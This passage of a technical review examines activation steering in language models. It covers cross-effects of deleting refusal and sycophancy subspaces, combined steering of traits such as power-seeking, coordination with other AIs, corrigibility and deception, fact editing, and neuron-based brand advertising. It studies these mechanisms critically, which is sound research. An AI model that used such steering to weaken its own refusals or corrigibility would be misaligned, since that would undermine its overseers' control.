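| Subspace deleted | Geography | History | Maths | Science | Opinions | Angle to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | +1.29 | +1.01 | +1.41 | +1.24 | +2.31 | 47° |
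| History | −2.57 | −3.06 | −2.48 | −2.40 | −1.69 | 74° |
| Maths | −3.73 | −3.84 | −3.72 | −3.15 | −2.27 | 79° |
| Science | +0.14 | −0.20 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +1.72 | 72° |
| Opinions | −7.55 | −7.82 | −7.41 | −7.13 | −8.28 | 44° |

Deleting the maths subspace lowers the margin on science by 3.15, but deleting the science subspace raises the margin on maths by 0.25. These two subspaces have an overlap of 0.84, the highest in the set. The overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain an asymmetry like this. Sharma and colleagues found a larger asymmetry between two categories of refusal in the same model. Deleting the first category's subspace changed the margin on the second by 6.71, while the reverse deletion changed it by only 0.21. These changes correspond to factors of about 820 and 1.2 in the ratio between the two responses' probabilities.

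About 96 per cent of the variation in the size of the cross-effects is between rows of the table. The size of a cross-effect therefore depends almost entirely on which subspace is deleted, not on which category we then measure.

The approximation for small changes from the first section helps to explain this. Let g be the direction in which the margin is most sensitive to the activation h. Deleting a unit direction v then changes the margin by roughly

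−(h·v)·(v·g)

and deleting a plane adds up two such terms. The category we measure enters only through the activations on its prompts. If these have similar readings along v in every category, the effect will also be similar in every category.

For example, suppose three categories have directions along the three perpendicular axes of a three-dimensional activation space. Let h = (3, 3, 3) for prompts of every category, and let g = (2, 1, 0). Deleting the first direction lowers every category's margin by 6, deleting the second lowers it by 3, and deleting the third has no effect. The cross-effects are large and asymmetric even though all the overlaps are zero.

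It is therefore not surprising that overlap only weakly predicted the size of the cross-effect on refusal. Over the last 12 layers, the correlation between the two was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.21 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B, so overlap accounts for about 18, 5 and 3 per cent of the variation. Among the larger models, the correlation was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern. When Sharma and colleagues removed more decision-related variance, by deleting four decision directions instead of two, the correlations in the three smaller models fell to 0.02, −0.04 and 0.10.

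The cross-effects themselves are not just damage from deleting part of the activation. Deleting random planes had effects 147 to 319 times smaller.

### Closeness to the decision

Sharma and colleagues propose that a second factor, decision coupling, explains much of what overlap does not. The closer a subspace is to the decision subspace, the more deleting it should affect all categories. On this account, strong cross-effects occur mainly when two categories overlap and the deleted one is also close to the decision subspace.

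The sycophancy results for Llama-3-8B fit this well. The maths and science subspaces are 11 and 8 degrees from the decision subspace, and deleting either one changed the other categories' margins by 5.3 to 7.3. The opinions subspace is 32 degrees away, and deleting it changed them by at most 1.9.

The angle predicts other results less well. In Gemma-2-9B, the geography and opinions subspaces are about equally close to the decision subspace, but deleting them had effects of opposite sign, and the effects of deleting opinions were several times larger. In Mistral-7B, the refusal category closest to the decision subspace, at 35 degrees, changed the other margins by less than 0.6, while one at 56 degrees changed them by more than 16. In one of Sharma and colleagues' analyses of the larger models, greater distance from the decision subspace was associated with stronger effects.

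The formula −(h·v)·(v·g) suggests why the angle is not enough to predict the effect of deleting a direction. Closeness to the decision subspace gives some information about v·g, but the effect also depends on h·v, the amount there is to delete. Deleting two directions at the same angle to the decision can have opposite effects if h·v is positive for one and negative for the other.

Neither a weaker intervention nor a larger subspace made the effects more selective. In one test in Gemma-2-9B, deleting a tenth of the component in the subspace instead of all of it reduced the effect on the target category from 3.26 to 0.09, but the largest effect on another category was still 0.20. With one direction per category, the average effect was 2.1 on the target category and 1.2 on other categories. With three, these averages were 4.2 and 5.1.

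### Why the results differ

The contrast between the two sets of results seems to say that geometry predicts cross-effects between meanings but not between behaviours. However, the experiments differ in almost every other respect too:

| | Kozlowski and Boutyline | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Concept estimated from | Average difference | Variation around the average difference |
| Intervention | Adding a push of fixed relative length | Deleting whatever is present |
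| Geometry computed for | The vectors they added | The subspaces without decision-related variance |
| Measure of geometry | Cosine, positive or negative | Overlap, never negative |
| Effect measured by | A separate question for each axis | The same decision for every category |
| Data | 992 ordered pairs at one layer | 20 ordered pairs at each of 12 layers |

The choice of output is probably the most important difference. When each concept has its own question, the direction g differs between questions. The softness question depends on something close to the soft–hard axis, so the cosine between beautiful–ugly and soft–hard is a reasonable substitute for v·g. When all categories share one decision, g is roughly the same for all of them, so the overlap between a particular pair predicts little.

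Sharma and colleagues removed the decision-related directions from each subspace before computing the overlap, but not before deleting the subspaces. The overlap therefore leaves out the part of each subspace that probably affects the decision most. This helps explain how two categories with an overlap of 0.84 could have such different effects when deleted.

Averaging also makes the first experiment more predictable. Kozlowski and Boutyline steered in both directions and reversed the sign of one set of results before averaging, so any effect that is the same in both directions cancels out. For example, if the rest of the activation became shorter after normalisation, the effect would largely disappear from their figures. It would still be present when steering in only one direction.

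Behaviours may still be less predictable than word meanings because they depend on longer and less linear computations. A test could add vectors for behaviours with separate outputs, such as flattery and long-windedness, and compare how much each vector changes the other behaviour with the cosine between the vectors.

### One vector, different prompts

A cross-effect that is predictable on average may still vary widely between prompts. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of variation in the intended effect of steering, using 100 concepts and two models, Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B.

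For each prompt, they ran the model on the original and on a version that called for the concept, and took the difference in activations as the prompt's own axis. They split the general steering vector into a part along this axis and a part perpendicular to it, then shrank the perpendicular part by varying amounts and steered at a range of strengths. The concept appeared at lower strengths when the perpendicular part was larger, but the text also became incoherent at lower strengths.

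Gao and colleagues picture this as a cylinder around the prompt's axis. Pushing along the axis moves the activation towards text that expresses the concept, while a sideways push can help or hinder, depending on its direction around the axis. They argue that the prompt's difference vector is not enough to work out which sideways directions help, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference when there are more concepts than dimensions. In two dimensions, for example, the difference (1, 1) could be one unit each of two perpendicular concepts or 1.41 units of a single concept halfway between them.

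If they are right, two prompts with similar difference vectors need not respond similarly to the same push. Across pairs of prompts, Gao and colleagues found essentially no correlation (−0.034) between the similarity of the difference vectors and the similarity of the strengths at which the concept appeared.

This is weak evidence for the cylinder, because any other source of variation between prompts could also produce a correlation near zero. The perpendicular part is also hard to interpret. The difference between a single pair of prompts is a noisy estimate of a concept, as Scherbakov and colleagues' measurements with small numbers of stories showed. Much of the general steering vector may be perpendicular to that difference and still represent the concept, which would explain why keeping the perpendicular part makes the concept appear sooner. Shrinking that part also shortens the whole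 steering vector.

Gao and colleagues measured only the target concept and the coherence of the text, so they have no direct evidence about cross-effects. But if the intended effect varies this much between prompts, cross-effects probably vary too. An average cross-effect of zero could then result from increases in the other concept on some prompts and decreases on others.

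## What happens when several concepts are steered at once?

When we steer several concepts together, their vectors partly cancel or reinforce each other, the total change to the activation grows, and every pair of concepts can interact. Researchers have tried to prevent these effects by making the vectors orthogonal, or by rotating activations instead of adding to them. Some of these methods control several traits better than plain addition, but the evidence that orthogonality explains the improvement is mixed.

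### Adding several vectors

Suppose we add m concept vectors of length 1, and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of the sum consists of m squares, each equal to 1, and m(m − 1) products between different vectors, each equal to c. So

|v_1 + … + v_m| = √(m + m(m − 1)·c)

The length is √m at c = 0 and √(0.7m + 0.3m²) at c = 0.3, which is about 0.55m when m is large. Each concept's reading rises by 1 from its own push and by c from each of the other m − 1 pushes, for a total of 1 + (m − 1)·c.

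| Vectors added | Length at cosine 0 | Length at cosine 0.3 | Rise in each reading at cosine 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.61 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 3.32 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 6.08 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 11.58 | 6.7 |

Extra length matters because the longer the combined push, the more the next normalisation shrinks the original activation. Suppose each push is a third as long as the activation, and their sum is perpendicular to it. Ten mutually perpendicular pushes shrink the original activation to 69 per cent of its former size, compared with 44 per cent for ten pushes with a cosine of 0.3 between each pair.

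Weaker pushes solve this problem if all the concepts should rise together. But if one should rise and another fall, overlap makes the pushes partly cancel. If the directions for A and B have a cosine of 0.87, pushing by 10 towards A and by 10 away from B raises A's reading by only 10 − 8.7 = 1.3.

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports both negative and positive overlap among vectors for tones of voice in Llama-3.2-3B. "Concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, so if both are scaled to length 1, their sum has a length of only 1.05. "Casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46, which gives a length of 1.71. The vectors for personality traits also differed in length, by a factor of up to 2.8 at one layer, and the trait with the longest vector varied with depth. Without rescaling, the longest vector dominates the sum. Rescaling them all to length 1 prevents this, but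 the right strength for each concept still depends on the strengths of the others.

Orthogonal steering vectors don't cancel each other, but their effects can still interact in later layers. The second-order approximation has one mixed term for each pair of vectors, so steering with two vectors gives one such term and steering with ten gives 45.

### A proposed limit on combining features

Zhou argues that the number of features a model can combine has a sharp limit. The theory starts with a dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder's, that contains more feature directions than the space has dimensions. Each concept uses a group of these features, whose directions span a subspace.

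Zhou compares two such subspaces using interaction singular values. To compute them, we choose perpendicular unit vectors as axes for each subspace, write the dot products between the two sets of axes in a table, and find the table's singular values. These are the cosines of the principal angles, so the average of their squares is the subspace overlap.

Zhou's main concern is that two concepts can together activate features that belong to neither. Let γ be the number of active features per dimension and δ the number of features in the dictionary per dimension. Zhou claims that unwanted activations become unavoidable when γ exceeds the value that solves

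√γ + √(2(δ − γ)·ln(1/Δ)) = 1

where Δ is a safety margin, with 1/Δ roughly equal to 1.08·(δ − γ). Besides random feature directions, the derivation assumes that the network sets negative values exactly to zero. Zhou conjectures that the smoother functions in most current language models would soften the transition.

The formula has no solution for the dictionary in Zhou's experiment. With eight features per dimension, the second term is more than 5 for every γ between 0 and 1, so the left side cannot equal 1. The criterion behind the formula is also too strict. A combination counts as feasible only if some mixture of the active features has no positive dot product with any inactive feature. But any given vector has a positive dot product with about half of a large set of random directions, so even steering a single feature would fail this criterion.

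Zhou tested the theory on Qwen-VL-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. A sparse autoencoder decomposed the model's 4,096-dimensional activations at layer 16 into a dictionary of 32,768 features. Using 10,000 CLEVR images, Zhou identified about 500 features for attributes such as "red" and "cylinder", added random selections of them together, and measured how strongly the sum activated other features. Zhou defined collapse as the point where this unwanted activation exceeded a tenth of the sum's length. Zhou reports an abrupt transition to collapse, slightly earlier than the theory predicts. It is unclear how to interpret that comparison, because the published formula has no solution for this dictionary.

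Chance overlap between directions is a simpler explanation for an abrupt rise. Suppose the directions are random and a feature activates when its reading exceeds 0.1, roughly the threshold Zhou used. In 4,096 dimensions, adding two unit vectors accidentally activates an average of 0.1 features out of 32,768. Adding five activates about 70, and adding ten activates about 700. The experiment also measured only the autoencoder's features, so it doesn't show when the model's text would deteriorate.

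### Removing the overlap

The Gram-Schmidt procedure makes vectors orthogonal one at a time. It keeps the first vector and subtracts from the second its component along the first:

v_B′ = v_B − (v_A·v_B)·v_A

Two steering vectors can be made orthogonal by subtracting from one its projection onto the other. If both have length 1 and their cosine is c, the remainder has length √(1 − c²). *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.87 between the vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems in Llama 2 7B Chat, so the remainder has 0.49 of the original length.

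The result depends on the order in which we clean the vectors. If we keep the power vector and clean the coordination vector, a push along the cleaned vector leaves the power reading unchanged, but a push of 10 along the power vector still raises the coordination reading by 8.7. Reversing the order protects the coordination reading instead. With more vectors, those cleaned later lose more of their length. Among ten vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.5, the second keeps 87 per cent of its length and the tenth keeps 74 per cent.

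Cleaning also makes steering less efficient. If the vectors for A and B have a cosine of 0.87, we need a push about twice as long to raise B's reading by the same amount without changing A's. What remains of B's vector after cleaning is short, so estimation error makes up a larger share of it. In Scherbakov and colleagues' data, vectors from 128 stories had a reliability of about 0.92. If two such vectors had a true cosine of 0.87, the reliability of the remainder would be only about 0.6.

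The component that the procedure removes may also be part of what the concept means. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, propose a more selective approach. They match each activation from texts with a concept to its nearest neighbour among activations from texts without the concept, and take the difference. A small sparse autoencoder trained on these differences splits the steering vector into components, which they interpret by steering with each one. They report that a vector for unsafe answers contained components related to refusing requests, so a single steering vector can combine several concepts. They also report that removing those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

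### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether removing overlap helps to separate yielding from updating. A model yields when it abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees without offering evidence, and it updates when it corrects a wrong answer because the user supplies evidence. A good model should yield less and update more.

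Training often changed yielding and updating together. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset, yielding fell by 33 percentage points, but updating fell by 49 to 54 points. The average cosine between the steering directions for the two behaviours ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across four models and four datasets. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the two behaviours shared 32 to 45 of their 50 most important FFN neurons.

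To remove the overlap, they subtracted from each vector its component along the other original vector. Each cleaned vector is then perpendicular to the other original vector, but the two cleaned vectors are not perpendicular to each other, since their cosine is −c, the negative of the original cosine. Even so, a push along either cleaned vector changes the reading along only one of the original vectors.

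Ma and colleagues then steered four models on TruthfulQA, intervening on the residual stream, attention heads or FFN neurons to change yielding, updating or both. They called a setting selective if yielding did not increase and updating improved both when a reference note gave the evidence and when the user claimed it. Removing the overlap increased the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. The number rose from 0 to 3 in Llama-3.2-3B, from 3 to 5 in Gemma-3-4B and from 0 to 1 in Qwen3-8B, but fell from 2 to 1 in Llama-3.1-8B.

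The improvement is fragile because the test had only 120 questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, 53 of them measured yielding and 67 measured updating, so a single answer changes the updating score by 1.5 percentage points. After cleaning, the model's only selective setting reduced yielding by five answers and increased updating by three in one version of the test and one in the other. Ma and colleagues also tried steering in both directions, which gave each setting more than one chance to succeed.

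Joint steering did not benefit in the two Llama models. None of their six joint settings was selective, before or after cleaning. The algebra suggests why. For original vectors v_y and v_u of length 1, the difference between the cleaned vectors is

(v_u − c·v_y) − (v_y − c·v_u) = (1 + c)·(v_u − v_y)

If a joint intervention pushes towards updating and away from yielding with equal strength, cleaning the vectors changes the length of the combined push but not its direction, so it should have the same effect as before at a different strength. The same holds if the intervention pushes equally towards both behaviours. Cleaning can help when we steer one behaviour or use unequal strengths.

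### Setting coordinates instead of adding vectors

Ogasawara and colleagues avoid choosing an order by describing the activation in coordinates that belong to the concepts. For two concept vectors u_A and u_B, the method writes the activation as

h = z_A·u_A + z_B·u_B + r

where r is the part perpendicular to both vectors. It then sets z_A and z_B to the desired values and puts the activation back together with r unchanged. They rescale each coordinate so that +1 corresponds to the average of examples with the trait and −1 to the average of examples without it, or to the ends of the range in which steering works best.

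Parameterised steering, a simpler version without the change of coordinates, sets each concept's reading to a target, one concept after the other. Let concepts A and B have directions u_A = (1, 0) and u_B = (0.87, 0.49), with a cosine of 0.87, and let h = u_A + u_B. Both readings are then 1.87. To set A's reading to 3, we add 1.13·u_A, which also raises B's reading to 2.85. To then set B's reading to 0, we subtract 2.85·u_B, which lowers A's reading to 0.52, well below its original 1.87.

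With the coordinates, we can change z_A from 1 to 3 and z_B from 1 to −1 in either order and get the same activation, 3·u_A − u_B. But the activation's reading along u_B is 3 × 0.87 − 1 = 1.61, which is positive even though z_B is negative. Changing z_A by some amount adds that multiple of u_A, as ordinary steering does, so it also changes the reading along u_B.

The method adjusts the size of each push to account for how much of the other concept the activation already contains. Despite its name, it does not make the pushes orthogonal. It keeps the concepts separate only if later layers approximately read the coordinates, which means reading each concept along a direction perpendicular to the other's vector. Garg and colleagues' construction showed that a model could do this, but the method cannot make it do so.

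### Results for pairs of traits

Most of Ogasawara and colleagues' tests used multiple-choice questions about five traits in Llama 2 7B Chat. Besides power and coordination, the traits were wealth-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction) and myopia (favouring immediate rewards). Each trait's score is the average difference between the logit of the answer that shows the trait and the logit of the answer that doesn't.

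Sensitivity is the standard deviation of one trait's score when the strength for that trait is held fixed and the strength for the other is varied. It would be zero if the traits were independent. For pairs of vectors with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87, sensitivity averaged 1.51 with plain addition and 0.83 with orthogonal coordinates.

Most of that improvement came from setting values instead of adding vectors. Setting the readings one after the other gave an average sensitivity of 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set second. These average 0.67, lower than the 0.83 with orthogonal coordinates. Orthogonal coordinates treat both traits equally, but they did not reduce the average interference further.

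The results for wealth-seeking also show how much interference remains at nearly right angles:

| Second trait | Cosine with wealth | Sensitivity of wealth score, addition | Sensitivity, orthogonal coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Coordination | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Corrigibility | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Myopia | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

With addition, reducing the cosine from 0.73 to 0.03 lowers the sensitivity by only about a quarter, so steering myopia still changed the wealth score considerably even though the two vectors are almost perpendicular. Setting the readings without orthogonal coordinates gave 0.23 for myopia, almost the same as with them, as expected with so little overlap to correct.

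Independence is useful only if we can still steer each trait. Ogasawara and colleagues therefore also measured the range of the first trait's score between its lowest and highest settings, with the second trait held at its low or high setting. The table gives averages over pairs with high cosines. For the judged text, GPT-5-mini rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 10.

| Measure | Second trait | Adding vectors | Setting readings | Setting orthogonal coordinates |
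|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, logits | Low | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Llama 2, logits | High | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| Judged text | Low | 1.95 | 0.09 | 2.24 |
| Judged text | High | 2.79 | 0.16 | 3.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, logits | Low | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B, logits | High | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

In Llama 2, orthogonal coordinates roughly doubled the range in logits compared with addition, but increased the range in generated text by only 15 to 18 per cent. Setting the readings without the coordinates had almost no effect on the text, which is hard to reconcile with the large range this method produced in logits. The text results are the best evidence for the coordinates in this work. In Qwen3-8B, the coordinates gave a smaller range than addition when the second trait was high. With power high, the range for coordination fell from 1.08 to 0.02.

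Orthogonality also slightly reduced performance when Ogasawara and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to be more truthful, less toxic and less biased at the same time. Setting the readings raised the share of truthful answers from 63 to 84 per cent, while setting orthogonal coordinates raised it to 78.5 per cent. Setting the coordinates also did worse by 1 point on toxicity and 2.5 points on bias, although both methods did better than no steering.

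Warmth and sycophancy proved harder to separate. Steering Llama 2 against sycophancy alone lowered its sycophancy score from 85 to 46 per cent, but also lowered warmth from 61.5 to 26.5 per cent. Adding steering towards warmth raised warmth only to 30 per cent. With orthogonal coordinates, warmth reached 43 per cent at the same level of sycophancy, but more than half of the lost warmth was still missing. Ogasawara and colleagues found that activations for high sycophancy and low warmth remained close together even after the transformation. They suggest that some of their examples express both traits.

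In the same test, a version that adds fixed amounts after orthogonalising raised warmth to 42 per cent. By the formula above, adding to a coordinate is the same as adding the original vector, so the difference between 30 and 42 per cent must come from something else, such as different strengths or a different way of removing the overlap.

### Rotating within a shared subspace

ORBIT rotates part of the activation instead of adding a vector to it, which keeps the activation's length constant. Ghasemi and colleagues begin with a plane for each attribute. One axis is the difference of means, and the other is the main direction along which the differences between paired examples vary. They then find perpendicular axes for the subspace that contains all the planes, which has at most six dimensions for three attributes.

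At each new token, the method computes the activation's reading along each attribute's first axis. If no reading is negative, it leaves the activation unchanged. Otherwise, it adds up the axes with negative readings, each weighted by the size of its reading, to get a target direction. It then rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace to point in that direction, keeping that part's length and everything outside the subspace the same.

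For example, suppose the first axes of two attributes are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation's component in the subspace is (−3, 1), ignoring the other axes. The readings are −3 and −1, so the target direction is 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 0.8). Rotating the original component to this direction while keeping its length of 3.16 gives (3.09, 0.69), with readings of 3.09 and 2.40.

Rotation prevents the growth in length, so normalisation no longer shrinks unrelated parts of the activation, but the attributes can still conflict. If two attributes have equal negative readings, each ends up with a reading of √((1 + c)/2) times the length of the rotated part. That is 85 per cent for "casual" and "empathetic" but only 52 per cent for "concise" and "expert". The rotation also overwrites whatever else the activation stored in the subspace. Even a slightly negative reading triggers the full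 rotation, because the readings determine only its direction. An optional step adds a further push for attributes that respond weakly, which can change the length again.

Ghasemi and colleagues steered one, two or three attributes at a time in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The attributes were five tones and five traits, including humour, empathy and deception. GPT-4o-mini scored each attribute and the coherence of the text. They report that their method gave stronger, more balanced control and more coherent text than the other training-free methods.

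The ORBIT paper measures balance by taking the geometric mean of the absolute changes in the scores and making it negative unless every attribute improves. If one attribute gets slightly worse, a larger improvement in another therefore lowers the result. For example, changes of +1 and −0.1 give −0.32, while changes of +4 and −0.1 give −0.63. This makes average gains on the measure easier to interpret alongside the share of attributes that improved, which the paper also reports. ORBIT combines rotation with a rule for choosing which tokens to change, so its advantage over addition doesn't show how much the rotation contributes.

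### Successive edits to stored facts

Overlaps also accumulate when researchers edit the facts a model has stored. Steering ends when we stop adding the vector, but an edit changes the model's weights and remains in place during every later edit.

Many editing methods treat the matrix W, which carries the FFN neurons' activations back to the residual stream, as a memory. The neuron activations k for an entity such as Hyatt act as a key, and Wk is the value that the memory returns. In the simplest version, storing a new value v_new means changing the matrix to

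W + (v_new − Wk)·kᵀ / |k|²

For another entity with key q, the value then shifts by (k·q)/|k|² times the correction for Hyatt. If the two keys are equally long, the other entity receives a tenth of the correction when their cosine is 0.1 and none when they are orthogonal. A thousand equally large corrections in unrelated directions, whose keys each have a cosine of 0.02 with q, would together shift the other entity's value by about 0.02 × √1,000 = 0.63 times the size of one correction.

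In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived a similar interference term for long sequences of edits. This term is zero if the representations of different facts are orthogonal in the inner product that the editing method uses. In the language models they examined, overlaps between these representations averaged about zero but were heavy-tailed, with a few pairs overlapping far more than the rest. Larger models had less overlap. They concluded that superposition is the fundamental reason long sequences of edits fail.

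In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the interference by projecting each edit, before applying it, so that it has almost no effect on the keys of a large sample of facts they want to preserve. This improved most of the existing editing methods they tested over long sequences of edits, which supports the idea that overlap causes much of the damage.

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) later identified another cause. Repeated edits make the edited matrix grow disproportionately large, so the edited layers contribute too much to the output. Limiting this growth and stopping each edit earlier allowed 10,000 successive edits while maintaining the model's performance on other tasks.

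## Do interventions for competing brands interfere?

Yun and colleagues promoted pairs of competing brands in the same answers. How often a model mentioned a brand depended mainly on how strongly they promoted that brand, and less on how strongly they promoted its rival. This is good evidence that a platform can control competing brands largely separately. It is much weaker evidence that the brands occupy orthogonal subspaces, because they report no angles between the subspaces, and their method of choosing neurons tends to give two brands different neurons whatever the model's representations look like.

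### Why the auction needs separate controls

In Yun and colleagues' auction, advertisers buy neurons, which the platform amplifies while the model writes its answer. A neural network sets each advertiser's prices for different numbers of neurons from the other advertisers' bids, and the advertiser gets the number that is worth most to it after subtracting the price. Because its own bid doesn't affect its prices, an advertiser should have no reason to lie about what a click is worth. In one example, a user asks where to donate during a humanitarian crisis, and the Red Cross can buy 200 neurons for 0.372, buy 700 for 0.419, or buy none and pay nothing. Yun and colleagues train the pricing networks to earn revenue while keeping the answers useful, with an adjustable weight on user satisfaction.

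This argument for honest bidding holds only if the brands are nearly independent. The Red Cross's bid affects UNICEF's prices, and therefore how many neurons UNICEF buys. If UNICEF's neurons reduce the Red Cross's clicks, the Red Cross might gain by misstating its bid so that UNICEF buys fewer.

Independence also means that fewer measurements are needed. Three brands with nine possible budgets each have 729 combinations, but if the brands don't affect each other, 27 measurements are enough. Without independence, a platform has to evaluate combinations as a whole. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this, and illustrates interference with a generated image that advertises two brands, Alpha sports jackets and Beta bubble tea. With both at maximum strength, the model printed a merged "AB" logo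 on the cup.

### Finding a brand's neurons

Yun and colleagues start with cloze prompts, which break off where a brand name would fit. One of the prompts for Hyatt is "When travelers want a dependable premium hotel brand, I usually recommend". They then estimate how much each FFN neuron contributes to the log-probability of the brand's name, using a method called integrated gradients. It raises the neuron's activation from 0 to its actual value h_i and adds up the sensitivity of the log-probability along the way:

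A_i = h_i × ∫₀¹ (∂ log P / ∂h_i, evaluated at activation α·h_i) dα

By the chain rule, h_i times the sensitivity is the rate at which log P changes with α. So if we vary only this neuron, the attribution A_i exactly equals the log-probability with the neuron on minus the log-probability with it off.

Many brand names have several tokens. The log-probability of a name is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so Yun and colleagues also add up a neuron's attributions for each token. If switching a neuron off lowers the log-probability of "Hy" by 0.05 and the log-probability of "att" after "Hy" by 0.01, the neuron's attribution for Hyatt is 0.06. One drawback is that the sum includes a neuron's effect on completing a name the model has already begun, even if the neuron doesn't influence which brand the model chooses.

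A high attribution does not make a neuron specific to a brand. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment that used integrated gradients to look for neurons that store facts. Across 20 prompts with different correct answers, eight neurons were each among the top 20 by attribution for at least 16 prompts. Switching off a prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the target answer by an average of 8 percentage points. If those neurons stored the fact, the probability should have fallen.

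Yun and colleagues therefore rank neurons by a contrastive score, which compares a neuron's attribution for one brand with its attribution for others, so a neuron that makes every hotel's name more likely gets a low score. When particular brands bid against each other, an online score also penalises neurons that are important for the rivals. For each brand, the platform amplifies the k neurons with the highest scores.

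Such neurons plausibly exist. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked in Qwen2.5-7B for FFN neurons that respond to one named entity. Activating an entity's neuron at a placeholder word could restore the model's access to facts about that entity, more so than activating a different entity's neuron. The same neurons responded to aliases, misspellings and names in other languages. However, a neuron that helps the model recall facts about Hyatt may not affect whether the model recommends Hyatt.

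### Amplifying several brands at once

Yun and colleagues double the activations of the chosen neurons, a strength they settled on after testing 30 pairs of brands in Qwen3-4B. Multiplying by 1.5 or less had little effect, while multiplying by 3 often made the model repeat the brand names over and over, which sharply increased the mean and variance of the number of mentions. A rise in mentions can therefore come from repetitive text rather than a stronger recommendation.

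Restoring the FFN vector's length after an intervention makes the brands interfere even if the model keeps them separate. Suppose the neurons chosen for Hyatt account for a share s of the vector's squared length. Doubling their activations multiplies the squared length by 1 + 3s, so restoring the length divides every activation by √(1 + 3s). If Hyatt's and Hilton's neurons each have a share of 5 per cent, promoting Hyatt alone multiplies its neurons' activations by 1.87 and weakens all the others, including Hilton's, by 7 per cent. Promoting both brands multiplies the activations of each brand's neurons by only 1.75.

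The size of this effect depends on how active the chosen neurons are. If 800 neurons were spread evenly over the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, each layer would contain about 22 of them, or 0.2 per cent of its FFN neurons. Their share of the squared length is probably larger, because the attribution is proportional to the activation and so favours very active neurons.

### The experiment

Yun and colleagues tested 100 pairs of brands in each of Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-8B and Llama-3-8B. For each pair, they wrote three prompts that suited both brands. They amplified from 0 to 800 neurons for each brand, in steps of 100, and tested all 81 combinations. In Qwen3-4B, they also tested 20 sets of three brands, amplifying up to 600 neurons for each brand.

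Yun and colleagues first had a language model judge how likely a user would be to click on the advertised brand. This was expensive, so they switched to counting mentions of each brand after finding that the two measures gave similar heatmaps for ten pairs in Qwen3-4B. The heatmaps of mentions were smoother, but the researchers do not report how closely the two measures correlated.

Amplifying more of a brand's neurons consistently increased its mentions in all three models, with either two or three brands. The number of rival neurons amplified mattered less. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that amplifying several brands "inevitably induces cross-brand interaction", but describe it as secondary. This claim is weaker than the "near-perfect independence" in their abstract, because a rival's effect could be 30 per cent as large as the brand's own and still be secondary.

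### Disjoint sets of neurons are weak evidence

Yun and colleagues' mathematical appendix on attribution explains only how to add up the contributions to a name's tokens and does not contain the missing derivation of orthogonality. The May 2026 version of the paper also reports no cosines or principal angles between brands, no count of the neurons that two brands share, and no correlation coefficient.

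If two brands have no chosen neurons in common, their sets are exactly orthogonal in the FFN's space, but the online score can produce this result by itself. Let a and b be a neuron's scores for Hyatt and Hilton before the penalty. If the penalty subtracts the rival's score in full, the two online scores are

Hyatt: a − b
Hilton: b − a

Each neuron's scores for Hyatt and Hilton add up to zero, so at most one of them can be positive. As long as each brand has at least 800 neurons with positive scores, the top 800 for Hyatt and the top 800 for Hilton cannot overlap.

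The procedure would select disjoint sets of neurons even if the two "brands" were the same brand. Suppose we estimate Hyatt's scores twice, from different prompts, and treat the two estimates as competing brands. Small random differences between the estimates would decide which one gets each neuron, and the procedure would return two disjoint sets of 800. The selection rule therefore produces disjoint sets whether or not the model represents the brands separately.

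With three brands, two can share a neuron. Suppose a neuron scores 4 for Hyatt, 4 for Hilton and −2 for Marriott, and each brand's penalty is the average of its rivals' scores. The online scores are then 4 − 1 = 3 for Hyatt, 3 for Hilton and −2 − 4 = −6 for Marriott, so both Hyatt and Hilton may select it. Under this rule the three online scores always add up to zero, so a neuron can never have a positive score for all three brands.

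It isn't certain that the penalty applied in the main experiments. Yun and colleagues' description of them mentions only contrastive scores, which they computed separately for each advertiser. Without the penalty, the sets could overlap, but even random sets would share very few neurons. In Qwen's published configuration, Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with 9,728 FFN neurons each, or 350,208 in total. Two random sets of 800 neurons would have an average of

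800 × 800 / 350,208 ≈ 1.8

neurons in common. If all the chosen neurons were in the same six layers, the average would be 11, which is still only 1.4 per cent of each set.

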